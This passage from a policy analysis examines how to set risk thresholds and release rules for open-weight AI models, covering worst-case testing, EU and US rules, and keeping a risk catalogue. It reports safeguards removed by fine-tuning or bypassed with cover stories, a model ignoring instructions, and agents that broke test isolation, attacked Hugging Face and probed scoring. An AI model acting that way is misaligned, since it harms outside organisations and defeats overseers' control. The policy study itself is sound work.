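- Deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the industry, the local rules and any oversight. With public weights, it could be a hospital, a bank or a teenager's bedroom.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a bias in the training data.
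- Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Assessors concentrate on bottleneck skills, the ones an attacker could not do without.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies that make DNA screen their orders.

The risk a release creates depends on environment, threat and capability. A model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society's resilience allows it to absorb.

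Publishing a model's weights makes the environment harder to control and increases the number of people who could be a threat, so the same capability can do more harm. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They give no numbers, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a crime. If the model is hosted, filters and account bans stop 90 of them, and a 20% success rate among the other ten produces two crimes. If the weights are public, all 100 can use the model, and a 2% success rate produces two crimes. An official who would act when the hosted model's success rate reaches 20% should therefore act when the open model's reaches 2%.

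The gap depends on how well the hosted safeguards work. If they stop only 50 of the 100 people, the equivalent threshold for the open model is 10%. Tse and colleagues concede that hosted models are less secure in practice than in principle.

The framework also sorts the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and a few organisations have resources comparable to the model developer's. A hosting company can refuse some of these people, but published weights reach all of them. A professional team can remove a safeguard and share the resulting copy with everyone else, so rating a safeguard by how hard an ordinary user would find it to remove is a mistake.

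Resilience is the most original of the four dimensions and the hardest to apply. According to Tse and colleagues, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But a developer publishes weights to every country at once. If hospitals in one country have updated their computers and those in another are years behind, the developer cannot release the model only to the first. If the harm is an infectious disease, the least careful DNA supplier anywhere could expose everybody. A developer who takes resilience seriously would have to judge it by the least resilient country the harm could reach, and might then never publish a powerful model.

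Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This avoids some odd results that a fixed grid such as NTIA's can produce. But two people with the same data could easily disagree about whether capability has "outpaced" resilience, and the person making the judgement will often work for a company that wants to release the model. Developers could reduce this problem by recording their assessment of the environment, the likely attackers and society's defences before they see the capability results.

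### What each zone permits

The framework assigns each model to one of three zones. The assessment covers the original model and the modified copies people are likely to make of it.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously tuned copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, limit downloads to approved uses, or offer a hosted service while evaluating the release of the weights |
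| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a subject such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for closed models, because identity checks, filters and monitoring don't apply to a downloaded copy. The only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights, and it is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which other researchers defeated by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

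Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. Studies cited in the framework found that filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, since a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so they would have to retrain a finished model that lands in the yellow zone to use this measure.

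Some of the yellow zone's options are also less secure than they look. If a developer lets 500 approved researchers download the weights, any of them can post a copy, deliberately or carelessly, which would have the same effect as a public release. Having the researchers use the model on the developer's own machines is safer, although it rules out some work they might want to do.

A model can also move into the red zone after its release, perhaps because someone finds a better way to misuse it. In that case, the framework relies on hosting sites and other defences.

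### Testing the worst case

An ordinary safety test measures the model as the developer made it, while worst-case evaluation measures what a capable person could get from the model after changing it. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case evaluation necessary before any open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They cite evidence that larger models show a bigger increase in dangerous ability when stripped of their safeguards. An ordinary test would therefore be most misleading for the largest models.

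OpenAI ran an evaluation of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, having delayed the release in July for more safety testing. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker would, and compared the result with existing open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues report that the company concluded gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than what already existed, and published the weights.

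Comparing the modified model with closed models shows how it ranks against the best systems available, but those systems have filters and a company that can ban users. Comparing it with other open-weight models shows what the release adds to the tools that anyone can already download and alter. The second comparison is closer to a measure of marginal risk, provided that the testers put as much effort into modifying the older models as the new one. If they put less effort into the older models, the release will seem to add more risk than it does.

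Özcan and colleagues accept that the approach may seem sensible but object that it relied on OpenAI's own framework, had no external oversight, and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared, so OpenAI was at least right to test the model in that condition.

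Simulated tampering shows only what one team achieved with its budget and the methods available at the time, so "worst case" overstates the result. Tse and colleagues say that it gives a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract, but the weights stay public while methods improve, so later attackers may extract more. A catalogue should therefore record the result as "at least this capable", with the date and a rough account of the effort behind it.

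Developers also have to repeat the evaluation after important changes. The framework lists changes to the training data, later training, the model's design, the tools it can use and how the developer releases it.

### Releasing now or waiting

The choice between releasing a model and testing it further can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and causes a loss of 60 if it isn't. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, while never releasing has a value of 0. If these were the only choices, the developer should release.

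Now suppose the developer can wait for a test that reveals whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8. If the model is safe, the developer releases it and gets 8. If it is unsafe, the developer keeps it closed and gets 0. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, more than twice that of releasing now. With this loss and this delay, releasing immediately would be better only if the developer were already about 97% sure that the model was safe.

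Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test catches only half of unsafe models and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 0.05 × 60, or 4.2, which still beats 3. A test that caught only three in ten unsafe models would break even. The loss from releasing an unsafe model is so much larger than the loss from delay that even a fairly poor test is worth waiting for.

The result changes if a comparable model is already public. Much of the harm would then happen anyway, so suppose the release adds a loss of only 6. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6, or 8.4, and waiting is still worth 7.2, so the developer should release without waiting for the test. This is the strongest form of the argument that OpenAI and others make when they compare a new model with existing ones.

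But the argument also applies to benefits. If people can already download a comparable model, they already have most of what the new one would give them. Suppose the added benefit also falls by nine tenths, from 10 to 1, and the loss from delay falls from 2 to 0.2.

| | Release now | Wait and test |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is public | 3 | 7.2 |
| Comparable model is public, and only the loss shrinks | 8.4 | 7.2 |
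| Comparable model is public, and loss and benefit both shrink | 0.3 | 0.72 |

Waiting is again the better choice, by the same ratio as before. With a loss of 6, immediate release is better only if the added benefit is more than about a third of the original 10. A developer who says that a release adds little risk because similar models exist should therefore also have to explain what benefit it adds that those models don't. A good answer might be that the new model is cheaper to run, or that the old one comes from a company that customers don't trust.

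The calculation leaves out one advantage of waiting. Even if the developer learns nothing from a delay, other people can use the time to fix software or update their filters, which reduces the loss if the model is dangerous.

### How a moving baseline hides the total

If ten models are released in succession and each raises some risk by 5%, the risk ends up about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no reviewer saw an increase of more than 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase should change the threshold, but a developer has little reason to include the risk added by competitors' releases when judging its own.

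The keeper of a catalogue could measure every release against the level of risk on a fixed date as well as against the latest models. Suppose officials will tolerate at most a 25% increase in risk since January 2026 without new defences. The first four releases together raise the risk by 22%, and the fifth brings the total increase to 28%.

The fifth developer could reasonably object that its model adds no more than the others did, and that blocking it would remove only the last 5% while the four earlier models remain in circulation. The objection is right about that one release, and it is a reason not to withhold the weights automatically whenever a cumulative threshold is crossed. Crossing the threshold could instead oblige the government to strengthen defences, which would reduce the risk from all five models.

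The framework has a similar weakness in its advice on how thoroughly to test. It recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for an open release that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. Because the best closed models keep improving, an open-weight model that would have qualified for the most intensive testing last year may qualify for the lightest this year, even though it is just as useful to a criminal.

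### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered broader access through a hosted service and released the weights once it had finished its evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues.

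Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but their source for this account is a social media statement by Z.ai, the developer, and three of the framework's contributors work there. Z.ai's claims about the benefits need similar caution. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. The score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on browser software, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Anyone who had relied on the assessment of GLM-5.2 because the base was the same would have missed this, so the framework is right to ask for new tests after a change in training. The rise also shows how much ability a worst-case evaluation can miss, since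 GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June and another well-resourced team could in principle have trained them further.

In the model card, Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. Both can be true if the practice worked better than planned. Still, a company that trains a model for a dangerous skill should expect it to gain some of that skill, and could arrange the safety testing before training starts.

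#### What Irregular found

In October 2026 Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published its own evaluation of the released version. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose its own route, link several steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none of the tasks. No open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests. The first to complete a scenario had been Kimi K3 in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Closed models did much better in separate assessments, though the tests were not identical. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12.

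Anthropic found a smaller gap on a narrower task. Realtid reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests, but agreed to 64% of them when Anthropic's testers added a misleading cover story. Since a cover story defeated the safeguard this often, the two weeks of extra work did not make it much stronger, though Anthropic did not test the model before that work.

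Irregular also found that some successes were less impressive than they looked. In one test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training helped in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, because a model that remembers the original can spot the alteration. Memory would probably help less with a real flaw, which is often part of the original code, so a threshold based on such a test could give a false alarm. The model also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers explicitly told it not to, which is a concern for companies that plan to let it work unsupervised.

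Irregular's results came about two months after the weights became public, too late to affect the decision to release them. By then people were downloading the model heavily. Its Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

#### What the delay achieved

In the framework's terms, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model and released it in stages. The two-week delay helps by giving partners enough time to fix some of the flaws that the model finds. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, and a developer that sets a release date before it has test results will be under pressure to keep to that schedule whatever the results show. The delay would have worked as a threshold if Z.ai had also published the test result that would make it keep the weights closed.

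*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The registration requirement lasts as long as the company offers the model, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended with the release.

### What EU law asks of open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from preparing the technical documentation it requires of other developers if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training content. An open-weight model may not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts how people may use or modify it.

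The relief ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Protection from theft matters before release but means little once anyone can download the weights.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds a formal step for accepting systemic risk. The developer must define measurable levels of risk in advance, based mainly on what the model can do. After testing, it compares the model with these levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, or withhold the model.

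Open weights should make the most difference to the safety margin. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, a margin that is adequate for a hosted model may be too small for an open one. The developer still makes the release decision. The EU's AI Office can ask questions and impose penalties, but developers do not need its permission to publish, so it may learn that a margin was too small only when the weights are already in circulation.

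Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model can also acquire a developer's duties if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule could work for a company that retrains a model and sells the result, but an anonymous uploader who removes the safeguards is unlikely to fulfil duties such as filing incident reports.

### Which models the US framework leaves out

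President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for publishing a model.

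The order does not mention open weights. It neither exempts them nor limits the scheme to closed models, so the exemption comes from the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish that framework, and press accounts of it differ:

- Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed at the meetings, reports that a covered model must be closed-source and that the framework excludes open models in general.
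- Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describe the exempt models as American.
- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt.

The most likely explanation is that the framework leaves out all open-weight models. If a covered model has to be closed, American and Chinese open-weight models both fall outside the definition, and each newspaper reported the part that interested its readers. But no public document confirms this. The only primary source is the order, which shows only that the exemption was a later choice.

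That choice may change. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

Because the scheme is voluntary, the exemption frees open-weight developers from very little. They mainly lose an offer of help with testing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The government can still test open-weight models in other ways, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.

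Keeping the threshold classified may stop attackers from learning which abilities worry the government, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold or whether officials moved it afterwards.

### Responses other than withholding weights

Restricting the release of a model's weights is one possible response to a crossed threshold, but it works only while the weights are still private. Many other responses also work on models that are already public or come from another country.

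#### Duties on hosting sites

Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute or run models as the main place left to control access after release. A site could check the identity of people who download the riskiest models, watch for abuse on its own servers and remove copies that lack safeguards. Restrictions on the original often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy, so a law could require sites to apply the original's conditions to every declared derivative. These measures would make misuse harder for casual users, but they wouldn't stop people who share files privately.

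The US government has considered going further with Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that would have let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly give such a guarantee for any model, so the proposal would probably have worked as a ban.

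Officials have since discussed a milder measure. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that companies might have to state on their websites that they use a Chinese model. The purpose is to embarrass them, but the statements would also help whoever maintains a risk catalogue work out how many products depend on a given base model. They would be more useful if they covered models from every country.

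#### Controls on materials and stronger defences

Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This screening would still work after someone had removed a model's safeguards, but it can't help with crimes that need no special materials, such as fraud.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to fix the flaws first. Executive Order 14409 directed officials to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find and check software vulnerabilities and coordinate the fixes. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. AISI likewise says that people with access to the best closed systems can use them to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defence therefore depends on early warning more than the other responses do.

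Other fields have bodies that do some of this work. Özcan and colleagues mention the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. They suggest that such bodies exchange information with AI security institutes, so that chemists' concerns shape model tests and chemists get the results early.

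#### Export controls

Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. This shows that the government can act quickly and with very broad effects against a hosted model. Khawam concludes that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at points where someone still has control.

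Chips are one such point, and US rules of 16 November 2026 require suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the limit at roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The rules may slow the training of the next Chinese models and so lengthen the capability lag. But they restrict harmless training as much as dangerous training, so they are a poor response to a reading about one risk.

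### The dispute over restriction

#### Competition

A country that restricts only its own developers may push customers towards foreign models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese models are already the usual choice for developers who want to download and adapt a model, and cites tests that found them far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. If that is right, restricting American weights could leave more people using less secure models. Open weights also keep prices down, because any company with servers can offer the same model.

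The institute proposes that AI companies get protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Independent evaluation is better than leaving the judgement to the developer, but a promised schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, because failing a model would break the schedule.

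Supporters of restriction can reply that competition also makes voluntary restraint unreliable, since a developer who waits may lose customers to one who doesn't, and that this is a reason for rules that cover everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to the Straits Times article on the exemption. His company sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones faced more obstacles. Jensen Huang, who defended open weights when he ran Nvidia, had the opposite interest, because his company sold chips to people who run open models.

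#### Research

Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly when they have them. Much of this research could continue if only vetted researchers had access, but a university group in Nairobi with no contacts at the company is less likely to be given access than a well-known laboratory in California. Open release lets both work without asking permission, which is a good reason to publish the weights of most models. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it seems reasonable to restrict access even though some good researchers will be left out.

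#### Defence

Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American closed models blocked its requests. A defender that can't use its tools to examine an attack is in serious trouble. If it runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't depend on another company's filters.

However, attackers get the same model on the same day. They need to find only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to install every fix, which takes some hospitals months. The defence argument is therefore strongest for a staged release that gives defenders access first. That first stage has to be long enough to find flaws and install fixes, and two weeks is short for that. Closed developers could also weaken the case for open weights by giving verified defenders versions that refuse less.

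#### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and a scientist who publishes a model is communicating a result. The counter-argument is that people download weights to use them as a tool, not to read what they express. It is uncertain how a court would rule. A narrow rule that delayed one model because of a documented danger would be easier to defend than a general requirement for permission to publish.

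The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's content rules. If restrictions on release left Chinese models as the only good open ones, people elsewhere would build on models trained under those rules.

#### When to withhold the weights

The main argument for restriction is that publication is permanent, whereas a government that wrongly delays a safe model for three months can still let the developer publish it. The people who suffer the harm also have no part in the developer's decision, and the developer bears little of the damage. Özcan and colleagues add that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, so people who value openness also have reason to want some limits.

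These arguments justify withholding weights in a small number of cases. The developer or regulator should have a worst-case test showing that the model gives real help with a severe harm, compared with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the latest releases. There should be no comparable public model and no defence that could be ready in time. The order to withhold should also name the condition that would end it, such as the completion of a programme of software fixes, because otherwise it will tend to outlast the reason for it.

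Few present harms meet these conditions. Comparable models that can make fake sexual images, for example, are usually public already. A model that could coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus would be a much stronger candidate for withholding. But if a developer in another country published a similar model a month later, the government would have gained only that month, and would need to have used it to get DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

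## Who keeps the catalogue and how it is revised

NTIA addressed its proposal to the federal government as a whole and did not name an agency to keep the catalogue. Less than six months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked the order that led to NTIA's report, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the US Code.

The catalogue had been recommended but never ordered, so the revocation did not cancel it. Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024) reports that the agency's head described its approach as "monitor, but not mandate" and said the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely. The revocation did remove agencies' main reason to follow the recommendation. It also removed a likely source of data, since the order had required developers of the largest models to report their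 safety tests to the government.

No US body appears to have published such a catalogue since. Several are working on something close to it:

- The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due at the start of February 2027.
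- The president has also commissioned a report on risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.
- Six American companies signed a voluntary accord on safety in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to check compliance.

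The two reports could supply the first entries, but these will go out of date with the next major release unless somebody updates them. The accord covers how companies behave, and the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models have not signed it. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 involve a threshold only for cyber abilities, and the framework built on that order apparently leaves out open-weight models.

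### Who does part of the job

CAISI is the natural American candidate to keep the catalogue. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present form in June 2025, according to NIST. Its tests of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models produce the kind of results a catalogue needs, but they aren't tied to any published list of risks with thresholds.

The US centre is also poorly equipped to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, a few weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment came out, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation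 and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for loss of control, and also studies some social effects, such as persuasion. It publishes several times a year, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. Its guidance on open weights rates the available safeguards and labels the ratings as its technical staff's best guesses at the time of publication. The staff judged that filtering training data and giving auditors full access to a model were two of the most important techniques. Dating and attributing judgements in this way would also suit a catalogue, because later readers could tell whose judgement to question.

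Unlike AISI, the EU's AI Office can fine the developer of a general-purpose model under the AI Act and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on assessing risks, including one contract of six on sociotechnical risk. But the code leaves developers to define their own risk levels, and the strictest duties apply only to the most capable models, which excludes a small image generator.

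The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest coverage, reviewing the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, including jobs. A full edition comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no thresholds.

| Body | Risks covered | Public reporting | Sets thresholds | Can act on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
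| CAISI | Mainly national security | Stopped in summer 2026 | No | No |
| AISI | Security, loss of control, some social effects | Several times a year | No | No |
| EU AI Office and panel | Four named systemic risks, plus any others a developer finds | No regular risk report | Leaves them to developers | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Almost all | About once a year | No | No |

The largest gap is the lack of risk thresholds. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set out any specifically for open-weight models, and they cite a United Nations scientific panel that called shared thresholds an urgent need in July 2026.

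The UK has come closest to promising a catalogue. In its 2023 plans for regulating AI, the government proposed a register of AI risks across the whole economy, and in February 2024 it said it would consult on one. No public version appears to exist. The government's published work on long-term risks covers AI, but as a broad topic without indicators for open-weight models.

A small central office should probably maintain the list, with a specialist agency responsible for each entry, much as NTIA suggested. A health agency, for example, will understand a biological entry better than any AI office. The central office would chase late reviews, look for gaps between the agencies' fields and publish the list. Britain already manages its other national risks in much the same way.

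### What the UK's register got wrong

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit the UK, from floods to terrorist attacks. Each risk has a government department responsible for it, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the departments.

For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst form the emergency could plausibly take, excluding highly unlikely versions. They then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. This gives planners a specific event to prepare for instead of a general category such as flooding. A hospital, for example, can work out how many beds it would need if a flood displaced 10,000 people.

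Covid-19 exposed the method's main weakness. The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with an estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and for new infectious diseases, with an estimated maximum of 100 deaths. Neither entry described Covid-19, a new infectious disease that spread as widely as influenza and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found five main faults in the risk assessment:

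- Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to cope with a disease's effects and gave too little thought to stopping it from spreading.
- They did not properly consider how several risks could combine to make an emergency worse.
- They neglected long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment closely enough to the country's strategy and its actual capacity to respond.

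The inquiry also found that ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion and that the government had not learned enough from its own exercises. It recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios, bringing in outsiders to challenge official thinking, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

Most of this applies to open-weight models. If officials prepared only for the scenario in NTIA's weapons template, they could overlook the risk from a trained biologist using a design tool, much as the influenza plan did not cover a coronavirus.

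The finding about prevention applies especially to open-weight models, because the best chance to prevent harm from them comes before release. Their risks can also combine. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic, and the same model might help cause both. The finding about capacity is the easiest to act on. If an entry lists DNA screening as a response, its owner should check how many suppliers actually screen.

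Other features of the register transfer less well. Flood records go back centuries, and the underlying hazards changed slowly enough that officials needed to redo the classified assessment only every two years. Open-weight models can match a closed model's abilities in four months. Developers and criminals can also read a catalogue and change what they do, whereas a river doesn't react to the register.

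### A revision cycle

Four kinds of event should prompt a review. The deadlines here are suggestions.

| Trigger | What the owner does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Writes a short provisional note, then a full review | One week for the note, 60 days for the review |
| A closed model gains a relevant capability | Records the date, estimates when open-weight models will follow, and checks whether the responses will be ready | One month |
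| A major open-weight release | Repeats the entry's technical tests | Before release if possible, otherwise two weeks after |
| A date in the calendar | Reviews the whole entry | Every three months if it depends on the capability lag, every year if not |

The three-month review interval is based on the lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability the day after a review, nobody notices, and an open-weight model matches it four months later. An owner who reviews the entry every three months would find out about a month before the open-weight release, while one who reviews it once a year would find out almost eight months after it.

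Each entry needs a named owner and a deputy. CAISI's turnover of directors in 2026 shows how easily a task can lapse when it depends on one person staying in their role.

For each version, the owner should also record what changed, when and why, the evidence for the change, and who disagreed. Nobody should overwrite an old estimate or threshold. If officials raise a threshold from 10% to 20% a week after a popular model scores 15%, readers should be able to see that easily in the record.

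An entry can be unproven, active or retired. An unproven entry becomes active when there is good evidence that open weights add to the risk, and for a severe harm one sound test should be enough. Demoting an entry should be harder. The owner could need two successive reviews that reach the same conclusion, plus the agreement of someone outside the agency. Demoting an entry late usually wastes some staff time, but doing it too early may leave nobody watching when the danger returns.

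Owners should retire an entry when its mechanism no longer works, for instance because a software fix has blocked an attack everywhere, but not merely because the harm has become common. The entry on fake sexual images, for example, should stay active even if new generators add little to the risk, and its responses should target hosting sites and distributors. Retired entries should remain readable so that people can still see why they were added.

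### Revising the entry on loss of control

Loss of control is a good test of these rules because the evidence changed so much in two years. Executive Order 14110 included evasion of human control in its definition of the models NTIA had to study. NTIA addressed the subject in an endnote, calling the risk "as-yet speculative" and saying it could not yet discuss it in depth.

The endnote contains most of what a first entry would have needed. NTIA thought that harm would probably require systems with abilities beyond those then known and more permissions and resources than people then gave them. It observed that AI agents could not yet do complex or open-ended tasks on their own. An owner could have turned that observation into an indicator in 2024. An invented example of a threshold is an agent completing, without help and in at least half its attempts, a task that would take an expert a full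 working day. The strongest closed models had passed that threshold by July 2026, when they completed AISI's simulated 20-hour attack in most of their attempts.

That same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test of hacking ability, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

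#### What the break-in changes

The word "speculative" no longer fits the whole entry, because agents did exceed the limits of a task and harm an outside organisation. People discovered and contained the agents, so the break-in is not an example of a system that nobody can stop. The owner should split the entry into one for agents that exceed their limits and damage a third party, which has now happened, and one for agents that escape human control for long enough to cause a catastrophe, which has not.

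Whether either belongs in a catalogue for open-weight models is a separate question. The agents ran on a closed developer's models during that developer's own test. The break-in is not evidence of marginal risk from open-weight models, because withholding all of them would not have prevented it.

Still, open weights could make a similar event worse. OpenAI could halt its agents and study their records, whereas someone running an open-weight agent on a rented server may keep no records and may not notice that anything is wrong. An agent built on public weights could also download them to set up another copy of itself, without having to steal anything.

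Other considerations support the opposite conclusion. Few users of open-weight models have the computing power to run 1,200 capable agents at once. The most capable agents are in the laboratories of companies that keep their model weights closed, so new kinds of failure will probably appear there first. Hugging Face also used an open-weight model to investigate the attack.

Tse and colleagues keep loss of control off their own list for now. A catalogue's keeper should include it but leave both new entries marked as unproven. The owner should watch them more closely because of the break-in. If the usual lag of four to eight months applies, open-weight models could match those agents' abilities between November 2026 and March 2027. These dates are a rough guide, because the lag describes what models can do, not what they tend to do.

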